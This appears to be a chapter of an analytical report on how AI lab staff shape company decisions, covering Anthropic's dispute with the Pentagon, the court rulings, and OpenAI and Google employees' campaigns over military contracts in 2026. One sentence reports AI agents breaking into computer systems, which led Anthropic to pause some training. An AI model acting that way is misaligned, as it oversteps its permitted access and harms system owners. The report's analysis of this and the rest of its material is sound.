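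Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards against the misuse of Claude, resigned on 9 February, shortly before the change, with a public letter warning that the world was "in peril". Landymore, writing for the news site Futurism, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics", though it hinted at tensions inside the company. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma wrote that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and had not expected so many people to read the letter. He did not publicly connect his departure with the policy, and the timing alone does not show that they were connected.

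Anthropic did not restore its old commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the recommendations for the industry in a separate section and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's filing to sell shares that October that the company would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

Staff did not visibly change any of these decisions. They may still have prevented others, because managers who expect a revolt over a proposal tend to drop it before anyone outside hears of it. The publicly known cases therefore over-represent decisions that management thought staff would tolerate. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026 fits better with the claim that staff limit what the company can agree to, although its leaders had convictions of their own about those terms.

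### Why believers may stay

People who joined to make AI safe may accept a decision they dislike because they trust the leaders who made it. All three decisions came with an argument that Anthropic can do good only if it remains among the leading labs. An employee who accepts this argument can justify almost any compromise that keeps the company competitive, and can see the mission as a reason to stay.

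Someone who thinks the danger from AI is real, and that a careful person inside a lab can reduce it, has a strong reason not to leave the job to someone less careful. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, but Hubinger stayed. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, explained on leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after about seven years that he was joining Anthropic despite believing that companies like it might destroy humanity's future.

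Departures also leave a more compliant staff, as Hirschman warned, and rapid hiring adds to the effect. In a hypothetical example, 100 of a lab's 1,000 employees care enough about its mission to resign over it. Thirty of them leave after a disputed decision, and the lab then hires 1,000 more people, of whom only 50 care as much. The number of committed employees has risen from 100 to 120, but their share of the staff has fallen from 10 percent to about 6 percent. In the next dispute, managers will have more people who can take over the work of anyone who quits.

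According to The State of AI, Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and left after four months. He told Axios (*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had not seen the company compromise on safety, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners. By November he was addressing more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. His warning reached far more people than an internal complaint would have, but Anthropic lost one of the employees most likely to complain.

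Equity discourages such departures. Coxon said that Anthropic's shares begin to vest after six months, so he gave up all of his by leaving two months before then. He still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Employees with larger holdings have more to lose, especially when they expect a public offering to let them sell soon. Some will postpone resigning until they can sell, and by then the decision that outraged them may trouble them less.

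### Why the bond may still hold

As at OpenAI, employees who have sold shares can better afford to resign. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that some Anthropic employees had sold part of their holdings to private investors before the company listed. It is too soon after the listing to tell whether many will leave.

Rival labs would gladly hire Anthropic's staff, but people who care about the mission are less likely to go there than people who care about pay. An employee who thinks Anthropic has become reckless will probably not feel better at OpenAI or Meta. Anthropic's founders solved this problem in 2021 by starting their own lab, which would cost far more now. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, by Mowshowitz's count. Objectors could more realistically move to a university, a nonprofit or a government institute, but they would lose access to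 the most powerful models.

A lab can also lose potential recruits. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". If that view spreads, the most committed candidates will stop applying. This would hurt Anthropic's safety research first, where a few specialists matter most, but its commercial teams could keep growing for years without those candidates.

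### Equity and a long pause

The culture interview's question about stock concerns a real possibility. If Anthropic stopped training new models for a year or more while its rivals continued, its share price would probably fall sharply. If the price fell by 40 percent, an employee with $5 million in shares would lose $2 million, about five or six years' base salary for a senior software engineer there. Such employees would have a motive to oppose a pause, just as the threat to a pending share sale gave OpenAI's staff a motive to save their company in 2023.

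There is no direct evidence that equity has made Anthropic's staff resist a pause. No published survey compares employees' views on a pause with the size of their holdings, and the company has never tried a long one. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused some training in September 2026 after AI agents had broken into computer systems. No staff revolt followed, but a partial pause after an emergency threatened employees' wealth much less than an open-ended one would.

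The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and some employees have made binding pledges of their own. Pledges reduce the personal gain from a high share price, but donors still have a reason to want one because more valuable shares let them give more to good causes.

Staff could not vote down a pause. Anthropic told investors that the founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and that the employees' class of shares votes only on limited ones. Staff could again apply pressure by leaving, and researchers who came to build the most advanced models might well go to a lab that was still building them. Anthropic could therefore lose many of its staff during a long pause, even if none of them cared about the share price.

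## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, 2026

On 26 February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. It insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The government responded with two supply chain risk designations. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. Anthropic accepted a far larger penalty than Google had faced over Maven, but it is much less clear that its employees were the reason.

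### From contract to ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin set out the history of the dispute in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to deploy its AI across the department. The military's terms were already looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they had always included the two red lines. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its usage policy, so it relied on the contract.

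In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two red lines. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged arguments and draft language by email from December until early March. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI. After that, Michael could not give Anthropic an exception without departing from a general policy.

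Amodei gave a different reason for each red line. He argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. On weapons, he said Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. A better model might remove the objection about weapons, but the objection about surveillance would remain until Congress changed the law. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

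Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the first treated it as a danger.

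Amodei publicly refused two days later, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

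### What part the staff played

Nothing in Lin's detailed account of the negotiations suggests that employees forced the refusal. Amodei gave Michael reasons about the models and the law, and did not say that engineers would refuse the work or resign. His silence about staff is only weak evidence that they didn't force the decision, because warning Michael about them would have confirmed the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic was an unreliable supplier.

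Anthropic came closest to citing its staff as a constraint when it told the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Many employees had joined for that purpose, and some would presumably have left if they thought the company had abandoned it. But the leaders believed in that purpose too, so the statement doesn't show that staff constrained their decision. Showing that would require evidence that the leaders were willing to sign but held back because they expected people to leave.

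The evidence about Anthropic's leaders, however, suggests that they would have refused even without pressure from employees. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he repeated his views in a newspaper interview on 12 February. After that, he could hardly have given way without damaging his credibility, whatever his employees thought. He also refused within two days of the ultimatum, whereas Google's protesters needed about three months to change their company's course. But Anthropic's staff had more than two days to make their views known, because the dispute had been in the news since January.

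On 27 February, hours after the Pentagon cut ties, Amodei wrote a memo to employees that soon leaked to the news site The Information. He dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal as "safety theater" and praised Anthropic for keeping its red lines "with integrity". He may have written it because he feared resignations, or simply because he was proud of the decision. Since he had already refused the Pentagon's terms, the memo cannot show that employees had constrained him.

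Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, so its position had sympathizers elsewhere in the industry. The brief is not evidence of how many Anthropic employees would have resigned if the company had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that was right, the penalty S was at least the $2 billion assumed in the earlier model. At $2 billion, a lab that cared only about money would refuse only if it expected to lose more than 44 key people. Anthropic may also have expected a court to block the penalty. An even chance of that would reduce S from $2 billion to $1 billion and the threshold from 44 people to 24.

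Anthropic had hired 2,500 people, many of them for its mission, and could realistically have feared losing two dozen key ones. It had also weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, so giving up the red lines would have been a second retreat within a week. Staff could therefore have had enough leverage to affect the decision. But there is no sign that Anthropic's managers weighed this risk, and their own convictions are enough to explain the refusal. The most likely explanation is that leaders and staff mostly agreed, so nobody had to test that leverage.

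Whatever constrained Anthropic did not stop it from working with the military. The company had accepted offensive cyber operations without any known staff revolt, and Michael thought a deal was close even in March.

### The workforce as an accusation

Staff may have had little to do with the refusal, but they featured heavily in the government's response. Trump attacked the "Leftwing nut jobs at Anthropic". Hegseth cited effective altruism as a reason to distrust the company, accusing it and Amodei of hiding behind the movement's rhetoric. Many of Anthropic's early employees belonged to the movement, and its beliefs had helped the company recruit.

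Michael's case rested partly on an Anthropic executive having asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Yet Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. Lin found no evidence of whether the executive was worried about ethics, legality or Claude's competence, and no sign that the company had tried to stop anything.

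In Hirschman's terms, asking the question was a very mild use of voice. After this case, a defence supplier may tell its staff not to put such questions to contractors, or not to ask them at all. Executives may draw a similar lesson from the leaked memo, which Michael cited in court as evidence against the company. Lin noted, however, that nothing suggested the Pentagon had known of the memo when it made the designation.

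Michael told the San Francisco court in a declaration on 17 March that Anthropic employed foreign nationals, many of them from China, and that this raised the risk from adversaries. He said that other labs had the same risk, but that their leadership and conduct reduced it.

The worry is reasonable, because a hostile government could pressure an engineer through relatives at home, and someone with access to a model's training could try to steal the model or tamper with it. But every leading US lab depends on researchers from abroad. Michael conceded that other labs shared the risk, so only the Pentagon's opinion of its leaders set Anthropic apart. A chief executive's good relations with the Pentagon would not make a spy on the staff less dangerous. Stricter security might, but Lin described no comparison of the labs' security in the government's evidence.

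The timing also counts against the argument, because Michael raised it two weeks after the designation. According to the Northern District of California, his four-page memo of 2 March contained the government's entire rationale, and its explanation of why the risk had become unacceptable was about contract terms, hostile publicity and the executive's question.

Anthropic's best answer was that the government had already vetted it. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, told the court that the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects, after an 18-month review. Anthropic received the clearance while both red lines were in force. Ramasamy added that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new model before the military used it, and that Anthropic neither ran nor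 supervised those tests.

This evidence is a stronger answer to the general charge that the company could not be trusted than to the specific charge about foreign staff. A facility clearance covers the company. Individuals need their own clearances to see classified information, but researchers can shape a model without seeing any. Independent testing would help as much against tampering by a foreign agent as against tampering by management, though testers could still miss a well-hidden flaw.

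### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Congress had assigned challenges under the newer one to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to bring cases in two courts over nearly the same facts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713, from a 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate it |
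| Court | Federal trial court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |

Lin held that Section 3252 was about covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. By then the government had abandoned its main technical concern, Michael's warning that Anthropic might shut Claude down or change it during an operation. It was undisputed that the company had no access to a model once the military had installed it. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version, which Lin thought many software suppliers could do.

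She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. It never explained why milder measures would not work. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract.

Most seriously, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Michael had complained in his memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's ban. She also blocked Hegseth's order to military contractors, which the government admitted had no basis in the statute. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude.

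The D.C. Circuit had seemed less receptive from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the other designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war.

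In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, cited three main facts to support the exclusion. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority did not require a bad motive, because the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority was not persuaded by the point that Anthropic couldn't reach an installed model, because the company would shape the next version and the military could not keep using the old one indefinitely.

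The two courts ruled differently, but on different legal questions, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Their readings of the facts are harder to reconcile. The best-documented refusal by Claude happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how the military's version would behave.

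The judges also disagreed about why the government had acted. Katsas held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its speech. The timing of the ultimatum supports his view, since Hegseth had threatened the designation before Amodei announced the refusal. But Lin noted that the Pentagon claimed to fear secret tampering regardless of the contract's terms, and signing would not have removed that risk. Michael's attempt to close a deal the day after the designation is also hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The government probably wanted both to secure the clause and to make an example of a company that had publicly refused it.

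In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive, subversive acts because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress did not mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

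Her warning matters for employees at every lab. Google lost almost nothing by leaving Maven, but under the majority's ruling a lab that refuses a term may lose its place in the Pentagon's supply chain, even as a subcontractor. Managers can now tell objecting staff that the lab would lose far more than one contract by refusing, so the staff would need more leverage to prevail.

Neither ruling appears to have depended on Anthropic's foreign workforce. Lin discussed Michael's declaration of 17 March several times without mentioning the workforce argument. Katsas did not include it in the summary of reasons that opens his opinion, and Bot Mutiny does not list it among the Pentagon's reasons.

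This is a little surprising, because a foreign agent inside a supplier could be both "an adversary" and a saboteur, which fits both laws better than an open dispute over contract terms does. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, filed in support of the company, argued that the 2018 act rejects reasoning based solely on foreign ownership. That provision covers owners, not staff, so it would not have ruled out Michael's argument. Neither court tested his argument, so the government can still use it against another lab.

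### Appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

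The full D.C. Circuit has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing of Anthropic’s case likely for that reason. The case was still open in November.

The government had appealed Lin's earlier, temporary order in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while civilian agencies can still use Claude. Some parts of the government remained interested in working with Anthropic. Senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model in April, and Lin cited press reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model.

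## OpenAI and Google staff against their own Pentagon contracts, 2026

In February 2026, while Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, employees of OpenAI and Google pressed their own companies to refuse too. OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract anyway, but changed some of its terms after a backlash from staff and customers. Google signed two months later, on terms that lawyers judged more permissive than OpenAI's, and its staff did not get the contract changed.

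### The joint letter and the court brief

Employees of the two companies began with an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, they urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together". They wanted both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic was defending much the same red lines. The organizers verified each signer's employment and let signers withhold their names publicly.

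By 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic, 176 people from Google and 47 from OpenAI had signed the open letter, according to Lee (2026). A day later the counts were 573 and 93, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), and the total eventually came close to a thousand. Google had about 187,000 employees, so 0.3 percent of them had signed by then, compared with nearly 5 percent of Alphabet's staff who signed the letter against Project Maven in 2018. But most Google employees do not build AI models, and the signers were probably a larger share of those who do.

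Employees had a good reason to act across both companies, because the penalty for refusing a government depends on what rivals do. In the earlier model, a lab accepts a contract when L, its expected loss from departures, is less than V + S, the contract's value plus the penalty for refusing. As an invented example, suppose the contract is worth $200 million and the lab expects to lose $500 million from departures. If its rivals sign, the government can easily do without the lab and punish it severely, so S might be $2 billion and the lab accepts. If every lab refuses, the government still needs one of them, so S might fall to $200 million. V + S is then $400 million, less than the expected loss, and the lab refuses. Two labs could therefore both sign even though each would refuse if it were sure the other would too.

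Managers at each company could learn from the letter that the other company's staff objected, but not what the other company's managers would do. OpenAI's managers signed with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline, and Google had reportedly already accepted "all lawful purposes" for its unclassified Pentagon work.

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued the government, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed an amicus brief, which gives a court the views of people outside the case. They signed in a personal capacity. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they argued punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI. The most senior signer was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models.

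In his July 2026 essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner says that the nonprofit Protect Democracy organized the brief and that 18 of the signers came from DeepMind. Turner, then a research scientist there, recruited eight of them. He also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief on the company's behalf, warning that the government could use the same threat in any later negotiation with Google. Microsoft filed a brief, but Google did not.

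### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's talks failed. It had publicly supported Anthropic's red lines and said its contract protected them, but it accepted the "all lawful use" language that Anthropic had rejected. Some analysts found wide loopholes in the contract. Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power, apparently in reply to Amodei, who had accused him of offering Trump "dictator-style praise".

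Some of OpenAI's staff criticized the deal in public. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* mentions an alignment researcher and a research scientist, though the site is a weak source and gets the letter's date wrong. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics since November 2024, resigned. She said that the limits on surveillance without a judge's oversight, and on weapons that kill without a person's approval, "deserved more deliberation than they got". She was objecting at least partly to the speed of the deal, which OpenAI had announced the same day Anthropic's talks collapsed.

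After customers began to boycott ChatGPT, Altman apologized for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it, Nolan reported. By May, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, could read the published wording as "some kind of contractual guarantee" against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. According to the Pentagon, the military could still use the models for all lawful purposes.

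A guarantee on surveillance can rule out practices that a promise to obey the law would permit. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and use an AI model to combine it into detailed pictures of people's lives. A contract that allows every lawful use would therefore allow this unless another clause prohibits it.

It is hard to tell how much of the change was due to staff and how much to customers. Only 93 OpenAI employees, out of a workforce in the thousands, had signed the joint letter by the day after the announcement, and Kalinowski is the only person known to have resigned over the deal at the time. This was a far smaller threat than in November 2023, when nearly the whole staff said they would leave. Kalinowski also worked on robots and devices, so the military could use OpenAI's models just as well without her. Customers could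 cancel a subscription in minutes and move to Claude, whose maker had just become famous for refusing. Altman's wording is consistent with concern about the company's public image.

But the staff probably contributed to the customers' anger. A senior manager's resignation attracts press coverage, and the public takes criticism of a contract more seriously when it comes from people who work for the supplier. OpenAI also risked little by asking for clearer wording on surveillance. The Pentagon had just cut off Anthropic and had reason to keep its replacement, so it was unlikely to punish OpenAI for the request.

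### DeepMind's promises

Google's staff could cite promises their own leaders had made. When DeepMind's founders sold the lab to Google in 2014, the terms barred military use of its technology. In 2018 DeepMind signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and his co-founder Shane Legg signed as individuals, and so did Dean.

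Staff had already complained that Google was abandoning these commitments. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 percent of the lab, signed a letter urging it to end its contracts with military organizations, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. They argued that Google's work for Israel under Project Nimbus violated the company's AI Principles. Nine months later Google removed the weapons exclusion from those Principles, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote.

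In an interview that Turner quotes, Hassabis defended the revision by saying "Nothing's changed about our principles," because they had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner objects that the old Principles ruled out some uses entirely, and the original text supports him.

Ordinary employees could not enforce the founders' deal or the weapons pledge. Campaigners could still use them to decide whom to approach, since a person who has signed a pledge may feel obliged to act on it.

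### Alex Turner's campaign

In January 2026, officers from the Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in that department. He began a campaign to end those sales. When the Pentagon started to press AI companies for unrestricted terms, he also campaigned to stop Google from accepting them.

His account is the most detailed record of an employee's attempt to change a lab's decision on military work, but it gives only his side. He quotes nobody's private words without permission and says little about what people told him. "You can't verify my characterizations, so weight them accordingly," he writes. News reports confirm that the petition, the brief and the contract existed, but his account is the only source for the private meetings he describes.

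Turner decided against the methods of 2018. Google had already ignored a large petition about immigration enforcement, and he thought its executives had learned to withstand sit-ins, strikes and even mass resignations. He judged that Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit, because an AI company's work depends on a few people who are hard to replace. He thought ten such people might be enough, then settled on just one, Dean. Dean had been Google's 30th employee, had publicly criticized the immigration agency ICE, and could have worked anywhere. Turner believed that Dean's departure could leave the Gemini project "in shambles".

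A small coalition was also harder for managers to break up. If a plan depends on ten people threatening to leave together, managers only have to win over some of them. Turner imagined Google offering retention bonuses of $15 million each. If five of the ten accepted, Google would have spent $75 million and halved the threat, and the other five would doubt that leaving would still change anything. OpenAI's staff avoided this problem in 2023 because almost everyone had signed and another employer had offered to take them all. Turner says several senior employees told him they would back Dean if he confronted Sundar Pichai, but Turner designed the plan to work without them.

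He wrote to Dean on 9 February. At Dean's suggestion he emailed Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, and none answered. After Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, he posted a call to support the company in DeepMind's internal discussion channel. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He believed Google disapproved of organizing in large channels, so he noted who had reacted and approached them privately about a petition.

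About 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division signed the letter within a day or two. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic style red lines* cites an early New York Times count of more than 100. The signers asked Dean, rather than Pichai, to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed the red lines. Many also opposed warrantless surveillance of people outside the United States, but the organizers left this out of the main demand to improve its chances. Turner later regretted giving up part of what they wanted before negotiations started.

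He looked for allies outside Google too. At a conference in Paris that February, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI told its members it would poll them on a statement supporting Anthropic. Stuart Russell, who chairs its steering committee and has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, said on stage that the Pentagon's pressure was an "extortion racket". According to Turner, the association never held the poll.

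Turner expected Pichai to meet any threat from Dean with vague assurances, so he wrote a 25-page framework that Dean could demand. It would have barred the use of Google's AI in systems that select and attack people without appropriate human control over each engagement. It would also have barred turning bulk data into intelligence on people not already under investigation. Google could still have worked on missile defence, logistics and most intelligence analysis. If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", Google would have asked to see the legal memoranda justifying the intended uses and declined any uses that failed its standards.

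Under Turner's framework, a review body of seven senior employees, appointed by the chief scientist, would have advised on contracts. To make the plan easier to accept, Turner gave Google Cloud two of the seats and limited delays to ten days. Management could have overruled the body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would have disclosed that it had. The framework relied mainly on this disclosure to make ignoring the body's advice embarrassing.

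Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and proposed that he lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner says nothing more about the conversation. On 1 April he sent the framework to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to their subordinates, who said an answer would take months. Meanwhile, senior managers kept telling him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

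Turner infers from the final contract that Dean never threatened to leave, but this is a guess. Dean may have argued against the deal in private and lost, and the Pentagon's January 2026 policy left little room for binding restrictions, no matter who asked for them. Turner replies that Google could have turned down the deal in that case.

His bet also depended on one person being worth an enormous amount to Google. The company had many government contracts, faced antitrust cases brought by the same government, and had just seen Anthropic estimate its own losses at multiple billions of dollars. Losing Dean would have had to hurt Google more than the penalty it feared, either directly or because others followed him. Nobody of Dean's standing is known to have made such a threat, so the idea that a few irreplaceable people could stop a contract remains untested.

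### What Google signed

On 27 April more than 600 Google employees signed an open letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work for the Pentagon. Google signed the contract within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Turner had signed the letter, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit to set. He learned of the deal from a Signal group chat at 11.45 that night. The letter later gained about a thousand signatures, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan.

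The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". It states that the system is not meant for, and "should not be used" for, domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human control. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not legally bind the Pentagon. The contract also gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

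Bullock read this last term as an obligation to remove any technical safeguard that blocked a lawful use. The published part of OpenAI's contract seemed to contain no such obligation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. So neither the petition nor the framework in Turner's campaign had any visible effect on the terms.

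Google has a case for signing. OpenAI, xAI and others had accepted similar language, so refusing would not have kept AI off the military's classified networks, and it could have exposed Google to legal and commercial retaliation. The company told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. The DeepMind researcher who criticized the deal to Nolan conceded that current language models are too slow and too large to run inside a drone. He worried about the precedent, since Google may find it very difficult to tighten the terms once the models can do more.

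On 11 February, only weeks before the staff campaign against the contract began, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon weapons competition to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg, whose report Turner quotes, show that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review.

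That review could work because Google knew what it would be building. Under the April contract, the Pentagon does not have to submit each use to Google, and the company cannot readily monitor a model on a classified network. An ethics panel cannot review projects that nobody brings to it, and employees cannot object to uses they don't know about. In 2018 they could protest against Maven because they knew it labelled drone footage.

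### When a customer fears that the supplier will leave

Staff may have affected the Pentagon's view of Google more than they affected Google's decision. On 18 March The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped a military contract after the protests of 2018. A former official said the court brief added to their doubts. Some in the administration feared that Google would agree to broad use of its AI and then "bow out again". The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and the report does not show how much the doubts slowed the talks. Turner, who had introduced Dean and almost half of the Google signers to the brief, thinks he contributed to the hesitation.

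Such a fear could lose a company business years after a protest, even if the staff never protest again. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model would be worth $300 million to an army over the life of a contract, but that a sudden withdrawal would leave the army $500 million worse off than if it had never relied on the model. With a 10 percent chance of withdrawal, the contract is worth 0.9 × 300 − 0.1 × 500, or $220 million. With a 30 percent chance, it is worth only $60 million. The army would do better with an inferior model worth $250 million from a supplier with a 10 percent chance of leaving, since that contract is worth $175 million.

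An employer that expects this has a reason to avoid visible dissent and may listen to objections earlier. It may instead offer the customer more. Google's agreement not to veto lawful operations, and to adjust its filters on request, would have reassured officials who remembered the staff protests of 2018. No public evidence shows that the terms were written for that purpose, though they suit it. If they were, the staff's reputation for protest helped produce a contract they liked even less.

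The Pentagon has since made itself less vulnerable to any one supplier. Emil Michael said the Pentagon would "never again" depend on a single AI provider, and he named eight companies that had agreed to supply it, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. In the example, if other suppliers could take over so quickly that a withdrawal cost the army only $50 million, the contract would still be worth $195 million with a 30 percent risk of withdrawal. The army could then worry much less about buying from a company with restless employees.

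### Resignations and a union

People left Google over the contract one at a time. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, announced his resignation in June, and *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) takes its headline from his announcement. When Turner published his reasons for leaving in July, he knew of nobody else who had quit over the deal. He did not move to a rival lab and turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

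Two more DeepMind employees followed in October. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist, had said in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the contract, but stayed for another five months. According to 王's *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report, he told the broadcaster that Google appeared to have no power to veto how the Pentagon used its AI and to know little about that use. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes the BBC as saying it had spoken to several people who had recently resigned or were leaving.

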